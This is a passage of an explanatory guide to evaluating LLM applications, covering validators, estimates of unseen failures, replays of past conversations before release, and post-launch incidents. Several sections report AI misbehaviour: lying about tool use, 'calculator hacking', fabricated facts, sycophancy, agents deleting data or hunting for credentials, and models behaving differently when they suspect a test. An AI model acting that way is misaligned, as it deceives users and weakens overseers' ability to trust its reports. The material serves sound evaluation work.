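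The Bayesian optimiser improved accuracy by 3.8 points on average, and rewriting improved it by 5.8. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, and the trip adviser gained less than one point from either method. Yang and colleagues report that the Bayesian optimiser cut the prompt's tokens by 41% to 45%, although the token counts they list give 43% to 51%. The shorter prompts are a clear benefit because the developer pays for those tokens on every request.

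Optimising for the plain average is also risky. The average gives a friendly tone and a visa reminder equal weight, so the optimiser may select a prompt that improves the tone but makes the visa reminders worse. Conditional requirements carry too little weight if the validators pass them whenever they don't apply. A team should measure each conditional requirement only on requests where it applies, and reject any prompt that scores below a fixed minimum on a serious requirement.

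The best set of requirements to state in the prompt also depends on the model. The optimiser dropped 77% of format requirements, compared with 53% of requirements overall, because models tend to meet format requirements by default. Those defaults can change with an update, so Yang and colleagues recommend keeping one stable list of all requirements, testing the whole list for every new model or prompt, and then choosing again which requirements to state. If the team deletes the friendly tone from the list as well as the prompt, its tests won't show when a new model is curt.

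### Writing and checking a validator

To test the whole list again and again, the team needs a validator for each requirement. A program is best for anything it can count or match, such as length. For the rest, Yang and colleagues had o3-mini draft a step-by-step plan and GPT-4.1-mini apply it to each output. A plan for the visa reminder might be:

1. Does the trip cross a border? If not, return "not applicable".
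2. Find any sentence about visas or entry rules. If there is none, return "fail".
3. Does it tell the user to check the rules for their nationality with an official source? If so, return "pass". Otherwise, return "fail".

A person then needs to check the verdicts. Yang and colleagues sampled 20 for each requirement, ten passes and ten failures where possible. Without that balance, if 95% of replies are good, a validator that passes everything will agree with a human about 95% of the time. It's also better to hide the validator's verdict until the person has decided.

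A validator that gives 20 correct verdicts out of 20 could still have an error rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. When failures are rare, even a validator with a small error rate can flag more good replies than bad ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies lack a visa reminder they need, and the validator is right 95.6% of the time, the average agreement that Yang and colleagues measured. It would catch about 19 of the 20 but also flag about 43 good replies, so someone has to read the flagged replies before the team acts on them.

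Language models can be much too generous as judges. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a study in which a judge model accepted 65.7% of replies to prompts with ten instructions as fully compliant, while programs accepted only 21.3%. Xu and colleagues compared three newer judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, and found only moderate agreement on single instructions (kappa 0.53 to 0.64). Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average but hardly affected the ranking of models. A team that changes its validator model should therefore run the old outputs through the new validator before comparing scores.

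Disagreement can also show that the requirement is vague. Suppose the requirement is "Highlight any visa or entry requirements" and a reply contains "Remember to check the entry rules!" One reader passes it, another fails it because it doesn't mention visas, and the validator gives different verdicts on different runs. Rewriting the validator's plan won't settle this, because the team hasn't decided whether a general reminder meets the requirement.

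Two people should therefore judge the same replies separately. If they agree with each other but not with the validator, the validator needs fixing. If they disagree with each other, they should discuss the replies they judged differently, rewrite the requirement, and judge the earlier replies again, as they would after any criteria drift.

### Training people to write requirements

People can learn to write more complete requirements, at least when they can see examples of what they want. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 novices to one of two kinds of training. Before and after the training, participants looked at sample conversations or a working game and wrote a prompt to reproduce the application, such as a trip adviser. The score combined the share of reference requirements that the prompt described correctly with the share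 of intended features that appeared in GPT-4o's output.

Half the participants watched a prompting tutorial and practised with ChatGPT. The others used ROPE (Requirement-Oriented Prompt Engineering), in which a chatbot hints at requirements that are missing or wrong. ROPE can also show the result of a vague requirement. For example, if a learner describing Tetris writes only "Use keys to move pieces", ROPE may produce a version in which the pieces can move upwards.

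After 40 minutes of training, the ROPE group's average score rose from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the tutorial group's rose by 0.7 points. When an automatic prompt improver revised the tutorial group's prompts, the gain was still only 7.3 points. The improver added some common features but never the more unusual ones, such as crossing out the winning cells in noughts and crosses.

After training, the ROPE group left out fewer requirements, 3.2 per person instead of 5.6, but wrote slightly more inaccurate ones. They still scored only 41% on applications they could see working. The experiment tested people immediately after they practised a very similar task, and every requirement could be found in the examples. It is good evidence that practice with feedback helps people write down what they see, but it doesn't show that they would think of a requirement that no example contains.

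### When test results don't lead to a fix

A team can have a good list of requirements and good validators and still not know what to do with the results. This was true of 17 of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed. Some results were too vague. A tester told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising, which could have come from its tone, its persona or the length of its replies. Other results were precise but hard to trace to a cause, because the prompt, the model, the document search and various settings all affect the output. One participant asked colleagues what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, and the best answer was "we'll monitor for trends".

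Van der Maden and colleagues recommend three practices, based partly on what successful teams did:

- **Plan evaluation from the start.** One team used STPA, the hazard analysis method, to derive requirements and linked every test to one of them, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had broken.
- **Record what people notice.** One participant kept a list of what made outputs good or bad and turned it into criteria. Experts can help by explaining why an output fails instead of only marking it wrong.
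- **Change one thing at a time.** The team measures the effect of each change and records whether it kept the change.

These practices are sensible, but the evidence for them is participants' own accounts, and nobody compared teams that followed the advice with teams that didn't. The support for the third practice comes partly from a team that did the opposite and often started over.

Linking tests to requirements helps most when the results would otherwise be vague. A failed visa check is much easier to act on than a score of 4.6 out of ten, but the developer still has to find the cause. One way is to rerun the failed requests with the visa reminder as the only requirement in the prompt. If the adviser now includes the reminder, the full prompt is probably too crowded or contains conflicting requirements. If the adviser still leaves it out, the developer can check the wording, the model,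 and whether the application passed on the destination.

Before testing, the team should also agree on what it will do if the results are bad. For example, it might decide to delay the release if the adviser omits the visa reminder on more than 2% of international trips. Someone will probably object that 2% is too strict, and it is better to have that argument before the launch date is at stake.

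## Estimating what has been missed before release

Validators measure how often an application fails in ways its team already knows about, not how many other ways it can fail. A team can't count failures it hasn't found, but it can estimate how common they might be from the traces it has read. A company that already has users can also replay their past conversations with a new model to see how it would have answered.

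### How much a clean sample rules out

The formula for finding a single missing requirement works for any failure. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of traces, the probability that *n* traces contain it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose a rule about carrying prescription medicine applies to one request in 50, and the trip adviser breaks it half the time, so *p* is 0.01. The failure then has a 63% chance of appearing in 100 traces and a 95% chance of appearing in 300.

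A team that has read 300 traces without seeing a particular failure may want to know how common it could still be. The usual approach is to solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives the failure rate *p* at which *n* traces would have only a 5% chance of all being clean. Because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean traces, the team can be 95% confident that the failure affects less than about 1% of conversations, and after 3,000, less than about 0.1%.

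A failure rate just under 1% can still harm nearly 1,000 of 100,000 customers. The rule also covers only one failure at a time. If the adviser had 20 unrelated faults, each in 1% of traces, a reader of 300 traces would miss one fault on average and have only a 37% chance of seeing all 20.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet

The rule of three requires a particular failure to ask about. To estimate how likely the next trace is to reveal a kind of failure that isn't on the list at all, a team can use the Good–Turing estimate:

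chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen in exactly one trace / number of traces.

If a team reads 300 traces and 12 kinds of failure turn up exactly once each, the estimate is 12/300, or 4%.

This works because a trace removed at random from the 300 is like a new trace to someone who has read only the other 299. If it contains one of the 12 failures that occurred only once, that reader has not seen that kind of failure before. This is true of 12 traces in 300, so a 301st trace should show an unseen kind about 4% of the time. More generally, if kind *i* occurs in a share *pᵢ* of traces, the chance that the next trace after *n* traces shows an unseen kind is on average Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^*n*, while the estimate averages Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*n* − 1). For 300 traces the two are nearly the same.

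I. J. Good published the Good–Turing method in 1953, after working on it with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. Ecologists use it to estimate how likely they are to find a new species. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing by treating each new behaviour of a program as a species. If the tester hasn't seen any errors yet, the estimated chance of a new behaviour is also an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error, because an error would be a new behaviour. Griffin and Hauser's curve for interviews serves a similar purpose, but, unlike Good–Turing, it assumes a particular spread of common and rare needs.

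A 4% estimate means that about 4,000 of the next 100,000 conversations would show failures missing from the team's list. These might come from four fairly common kinds or from hundreds of rare ones, and they might be trivial or dangerous. Ecologists use a separate formula, Chao's lower bound, to estimate the minimum number of missing kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) mentions it alongside Good–Turing. If *f*₁ kinds have been seen once and *f*₂ twice, at least about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) kinds remain unseen. With 12 kinds seen once and six seen twice, that would be 144/12, or 12 more. *Blind-Spot Mass* also extends the idea of missing cases to situations that have come up too rarely for a system to handle them reliably. That seems sensible, since one bad itinerary is often not enough to write a good requirement from.

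The 4% is also imprecise. By luck alone, the number of kinds seen once could easily have been six or 18, which would give 2% or 6%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical guarantee that is much looser. With 95% probability, the estimate from *N* traces lies within

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/*N*)

of the true value, which for 300 traces is about 30 percentage points. The guarantee has to hold for every possible pattern of failures, so the error will normally be far smaller. Still, a team shouldn't treat a fall from 5% to 4% as progress. It would take nearly 29,000 traces to bring the guaranteed error down to three points.

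### When the estimate is too low

The calculation assumes that each trace contains at most one kind of failure. But an itinerary can both omit the visa reminder and schedule a museum visit on a day the museum is closed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also notes that one test input can belong to several species. When traces can contain several kinds of failure, the formula gives the average number of new kinds per trace, which is at least as high as the chance of seeing any new kind. If reviewers record only the first failure in each trace, the assumption holds, but the estimate leaves out failures that tend to come second.

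The estimate also depends on people using the application the same way after release, so one based on April traces or simulated requests may not hold for real travellers in the storm season.

The most serious problem is that the reader has to recognise the failure. If the reader doesn't notice missing visa reminders, the estimate could be zero even if every trip abroad lacks one, and a less attentive reader will generally get a more reassuring number. One way to check is to give a second reader, preferably a travel agent, some of the traces that the first reader passed. If the second reader finds new kinds of failure, the first estimate was too low.

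The estimate also depends on how the team groups its notes. Two notes about missing travel time could count as one kind seen twice or as two kinds each seen once, and this choice would change the estimate based on 300 traces by 0.7 percentage points. The team should decide on its groups before counting.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

An LLM adviser may usually answer a request safely but give a dangerous answer one time in a thousand. The team can discover this before release by running the same request many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour the request's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among many more requests.

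Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it approximately follows

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*).

They estimate *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest requests in the test. According to this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks −log *Q* by the same factor. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third each time:

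| Number of requests | −log *Q* | Chance that the worst request gets a dangerous reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% | Forecast |

A team that stopped testing at 1,000 requests might accept a 1% chance of the worst one going wrong. With 100,000 users, it should expect somebody to send a request with about a one-in-eight chance of going wrong.

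To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances, then forecast the results for large sets from small ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a wider comparison of worst requests, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. In a test closer to product development, they generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average.

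An error of a factor of ten is tolerable when the alternative is no estimate at all. But the method works only for a behaviour that someone has already defined, and it assumes that later requests resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when later requests differ, and their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the test. Repeated sampling also creates a lot of work, because running 1,000 requests 100 times each produces 100,000 replies for a validator to check. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by reading the probability of a specific answer directly from the model. A team that rents its model may not be able to do that.

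### Replaying past conversations with a new model

All these estimates are only as good as the requests behind them. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which takes its requests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
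2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close to the real product as possible.
3. Have an automated system search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. Write instructions for a grader, a model that checks for one kind of misbehaviour, and don't change them afterwards. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

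For the trip adviser, the log might contain the message "china in july, ideas?" and the old model's itinerary. The replay keeps the message and has the new model answer it. If a validator finds that 6% of the new replies about trips abroad lack a visa reminder, the team can expect roughly the same rate after release.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false statements about using tools.

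Williams and colleagues filed a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed a revised set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore couldn't have fitted the forecasts to the results, but the main forecasts date from after the release. They made all the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

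### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One is "Challenging Prompts", a test OpenAI already used before launches, made up of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The other is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a problem would become more or less common. Among kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, it was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Across all tracked kinds of misbehaviour, including ones that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

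The 92% is based on only 13 cases, and only four of them come from GPT-5.4. A quirk of the scoring also lowered the score of Challenging Prompts. It found no extremist content from any of the models, so it predicted no change in extremism at each of the three launches, and each prediction counted as an error. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. When small changes in frequency are also included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation still looks better, but its lead is smaller than in the headline figures.

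Forecasting the actual rates was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

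The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the previous model's rate. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they increased. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all its forecasts. For a problem that affects ten replies in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

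Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that nothing would change. It came closer to the true rate for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It came closer for eight of the 11 rates that had changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine that had changed less. A team most needs to know about large changes, but before release it doesn't know which rates will change.

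The evidence against Challenging Prompts is also weaker than it first appeared. The simulation gave better estimates than Challenging Prompts for six of nine kinds of disallowed content, and its average advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results, so they don't treat the result as confirmation. The forecasts from March, the only ones available at launch, did not significantly beat either method.

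### What caused the large errors

A forecast can be wrong because users' requests have changed or because the simulation doesn't match the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its earlier conversations with users. In a perfect simulation, the model would misbehave as often as it had in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulation.

Most of the largest errors came from imperfections in the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because a company can repair its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. A product team should run its replays through the complete application, with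 the same document search, settings and length limits, because the model alone may behave quite differently.

Some of the remaining error came from using old conversations. The same model's rate of misbehaviour varied from week to week, often by more than the difference between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

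By July the median error was 1.2-fold when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The simulation had apparently improved, but this figure isn't comparable with the earlier 1.5-fold because it measures only how well the simulation reproduces a model already in use. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A team that wants to learn from its forecasts should keep the version of the code that produced them.

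For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared a replay with the new model to a replay with the old one, rather than to the old model's real conversations. This is good practice for any team, because faults in the simulation then affect both models. If the trip adviser omits the visa reminder in 3% of replays with the old model and 10% with the new one, the difference is probably real even if both figures are somewhat off.

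### A failure that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replays can reveal new kinds of failure. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had no category for it at the time. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, their automated search found the behaviour, so the same test run before release would have revealed it. The old conversations only needed to contain requests that triggered the failure in the new model, not examples of the failure itself.

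This was the only new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from those releases, and it was relatively common, so it shows little about how well the search would find rarer kinds. After GPT-5.4's release, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They had calculated in advance that finding nothing would rule out new kinds of misbehaviour that affect more than about 0.003% of replies, or 20 in 700,000. The calculation assumes that the search detects anything that occurs at least ten times. This is a strong assumption, because a search that doesn't classify something as misbehaviour could miss it thousands of times.

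Simulations can also miss failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has only a 63% chance of containing the behaviour at least once, and a 95% chance requires about 600,000 replies. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. For failures that rare, a team still needs hazard analysis and requests designed to provoke them.

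Replays do have an advantage over designed tests. Models often recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conventional tests.

### Replaying public conversations

Most teams don't have a million conversations of their own, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replays correctly identified which model would misbehave more often, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

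Forecasts from WildChat are more accurate than one might expect, given that its conversations are old and involve much weaker models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison of forecast and real rates to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within about 11-fold of the real rate. GPT-5.1 committed calculator hacking about as often in the WildChat replays as in real use. But the errors were around 37 times larger for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work, than for other kinds. WildChat contains little such use. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations the user sent no more than two messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

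The trip adviser's team could search WildChat for travel questions and run them through a prototype before it has any customers. Real people wrote these questions, and they left out details that simulated users tend to supply. But they were using a free general chatbot, so they had no reason to ask about a refund or a booking with the company. Both studies also checked their forecasts only against ChatGPT, which serves much the same purpose as the chatbot in WildChat, so the errors could be considerably larger for a specialised product.

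### Replaying agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is riskier when the application can take actions. If a new booking assistant is tested on last month's requests with real tools, it may buy several hundred flights. The results could also be unrealistic, because last month's fares are no longer available.

Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having another language model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. When the agent tries to run a command or contact a website, the simulator writes a plausible response. It can consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and network services that it can read but not change.

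As a test of realism, a model was shown pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% when the simulation had all of it, almost the 50% expected if the model couldn't tell them apart. When GPT-5.4's sessions were replayed with GPT-5.4, misbehaviour was about as common as in the real ones.

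A travel company could do something similar with its records of what airlines and hotels returned. It should keep the failures, such as timeouts and sold-out flights, because a booking assistant is most likely to go wrong when it encounters them. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

OpenAI (2026) reports a more recent simulation, on 54,218 coding tasks, in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's sessions for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Although the total fell, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

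Astra also seems to have been more suspicious of the simulation. Its written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from several models. The drop in serious flags was similar after OpenAI excluded sessions in which either model showed this awareness. That is reassuring, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Replays passed for real use with GPT-5.2, but a team can't assume they always will.

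### What a replay can't show

A first product has no past conversations to replay. The team can start with public conversations, then save conversations from a pilot or a silent run if users agree. Even a successful pilot gives a small sample. If a particular failure appears in none of 2,000 replays, the 95% upper bound on its rate is still about 0.15%, by the rule of three.

A replay also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how users would react. If the new adviser answers "china in july, ideas?" by asking which passport the traveller holds, the log has no answer to that question, so the team can't tell whether the traveller would have replied or given up. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. But they were measuring problems such as hateful content and invented facts, which a grader can usually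 spot in a single reply. Whether a conversation ends with a usable travel plan probably depends much more on what the user does next.

Later messages in the log respond to the old model's replies. Suppose the old adviser mentioned visas in its first reply and the traveller then asked about hotels. When the team replays the hotel question, the visa reminder is already in the conversation, so the new adviser doesn't need to add one. For requirements that matter at the start of a conversation, the team should count only replays of opening messages.

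New abilities also change what people ask for. Once the trip adviser can make bookings, travellers will ask it to change names on tickets and split payments between friends. Few of those requests will be in a log from when it could only give advice. Williams and colleagues tested successive versions of the same chatbot and warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after such a change.

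Finally, a forecast about 20 known kinds of misbehaviour covers only those 20. OpenAI's automated search looks for other kinds, but only of misaligned behaviour, and most missing requirements for a travel product don't involve misalignment. For example, an adviser that doesn't tell a family with an evening flight where to leave their suitcases hasn't lied or broken a rule. Every grader would pass the reply, and the forecast could still be accurate. The team would learn about this requirement by clustering what users ask for, or from a traveller who had nowhere to leave a suitcase.

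## Gaps that appeared after launch

Some missing requirements become apparent only after launch. Companies rarely explain in detail how they missed them, but a few have, and in one case a tribunal did. These accounts include some of what the team knew beforehand, which helps readers judge whether another method could have found the gap in time.

### Air Canada and the refund rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline doesn't consider requests made after the trip.

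Moffatt paid full price, applied for the discount within a week and didn't get it. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

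The missing requirement was something like "If a customer asks about bereavement fares, tell them to apply before they travel." Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model, but a team could find this gap without knowing anything about language models. They could ask support staff which fare rules customers most often get wrong, ask the chatbot about those rules, and compare its answers with the policy pages. The questions would have to be specific, because an answer to a related question might leave out the rule. Moffatt also phoned an employee that day to ask how large the discount would be, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule either.

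### Bing's long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chat feature built on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, and opened it to a limited group of people in over 169 countries. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft hadn't intended. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes imitated the user's tone.

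According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), experts began trying to make GPT-4 misbehave in late summer 2022 and later did the same with the Bing features. Other testers looked for weaknesses without trying to abuse the product. After launch, however, some users chatted with the search engine for entertainment for up to two hours, a use that Microsoft admitted it "didn't fully envision".

The chatbot needed to keep its intended tone however long a conversation lasted, and Microsoft dealt with this requirement by preventing long conversations. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a limit of five questions per session and 50 per day, and noted that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit was quick to introduce, but it ended the use that Microsoft had just discovered.

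Microsoft wrote that this kind of improvement "can't be done solely in the lab". That seems true of the discovery that people would chat to a search engine for fun, but less so of the loss of tone, which a few employees told to keep talking for an hour would probably have noticed. User ratings were little help, since 71% of them were positive in the same week and a rating of one answer doesn't measure how a long conversation went.

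### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and then restored the previous version.

OpenAI's public guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff had discussed the risk for some time, but that none of the pre-launch tests measured it, so the written requirement had no validator.

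Before the release, some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI released the update because those users had reacted well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. One change in the update was to train the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the training signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also counted those ratings, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up would tend to do well on it whether or not its advice was good.

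Error analysis could have made the testers' unease more useful. If they had noted which replies bothered them and why, they might have grouped some under "agrees with a bad plan" and counted how often it happened. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when the measurements look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early.

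### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Users protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that suddenly withdrawing a model people depended on in their work had been a mistake (post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg, 2025).

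*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Another common complaint was that OpenAI had taken away the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical users, so the percentages don't show how common either was among users overall.

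*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on attachment supports reading the protest as grief rather than as a rational judgment about lost capability. Grief explains only part of the protest, because some users also relied on GPT-4o for work. One user in Lai's sample had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o, it acknowledged that some customers had needed more time to move their work after the earlier removal.

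The missing requirement concerned the release: "Before removing a model that people rely on, give them notice and time to switch." Nobody could have found it by reading GPT-5's outputs. A hazard analysis that included the developers' own actions might have found it, because removing a model without warning is an action taken at the wrong time. Interviewers could also have asked heavy users what they would do if GPT-4o disappeared tomorrow.

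OpenAI had some idea of users' attachment. Its *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, mentioned early testers who used phrases like "This is our last day together" and described these cases as apparently harmless but worth studying further. Altman's post said OpenAI had been tracking attachment for about a year. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users, yet four months later it left most of them with a single default. Futurism's *What Obsession?* nevertheless describes the company as blindsided by how strongly people felt.

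After the protest, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI gave 15 days' notice when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It said that newer models had become warmer and better at creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share comes to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users, and it doesn't measure how much each of them would lose.

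OpenAI also had a reason not to encourage the attachment. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for replies that foster unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI therefore had to avoid making users dependent on a model while treating those who already were with some care, and a design that helps with one of these goals can make the other harder.

Other companies may not have learned much from this. Google replaced its older Assistant with Gemini on mobile devices in September 2026, and Sharma (2026), in *Users say 'Gemini as the Google Assistant is a disaster'*, reports complaints on Reddit that Gemini was less reliable at making calls and setting timers. These complaints don't show how common the problem was, but a list of the old Assistant's everyday tasks, made before launch, would surely have started with timers.

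### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Evidence before release | Problem after release | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: the model reasons less by default | Slightly worse results, but much faster | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
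| 26 March: the software deletes old reasoning once after an hour's break | Passed code reviews and automated tests | A bug deleted it on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful | 10 April |
| 16 April: the prompt limits the length of messages | Several weeks of tests with no decline | One of a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop | 20 April |

The second change was an ordinary bug. Anthropic knew that the agent needed its earlier reasoning and thought the software was keeping it, so no requirement was missing.

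Anthropic made the first change, lowering the default setting for everyone, because some users had complained of waits so long that the program seemed frozen. But it had no requirement for cases where speed and quality conflict. Users later said they would rather start with the more intelligent setting and choose the faster one for simple tasks. Anthropic wouldn't have learned this from usage data, because most people kept the new default even after it added notices about how to change the setting.

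The third change also involved conflicting requirements. The new instruction limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and combined with other prompt changes, it made the code worse. Anthropic found the effect by removing lines from the prompt and running a wider set of tests than before.

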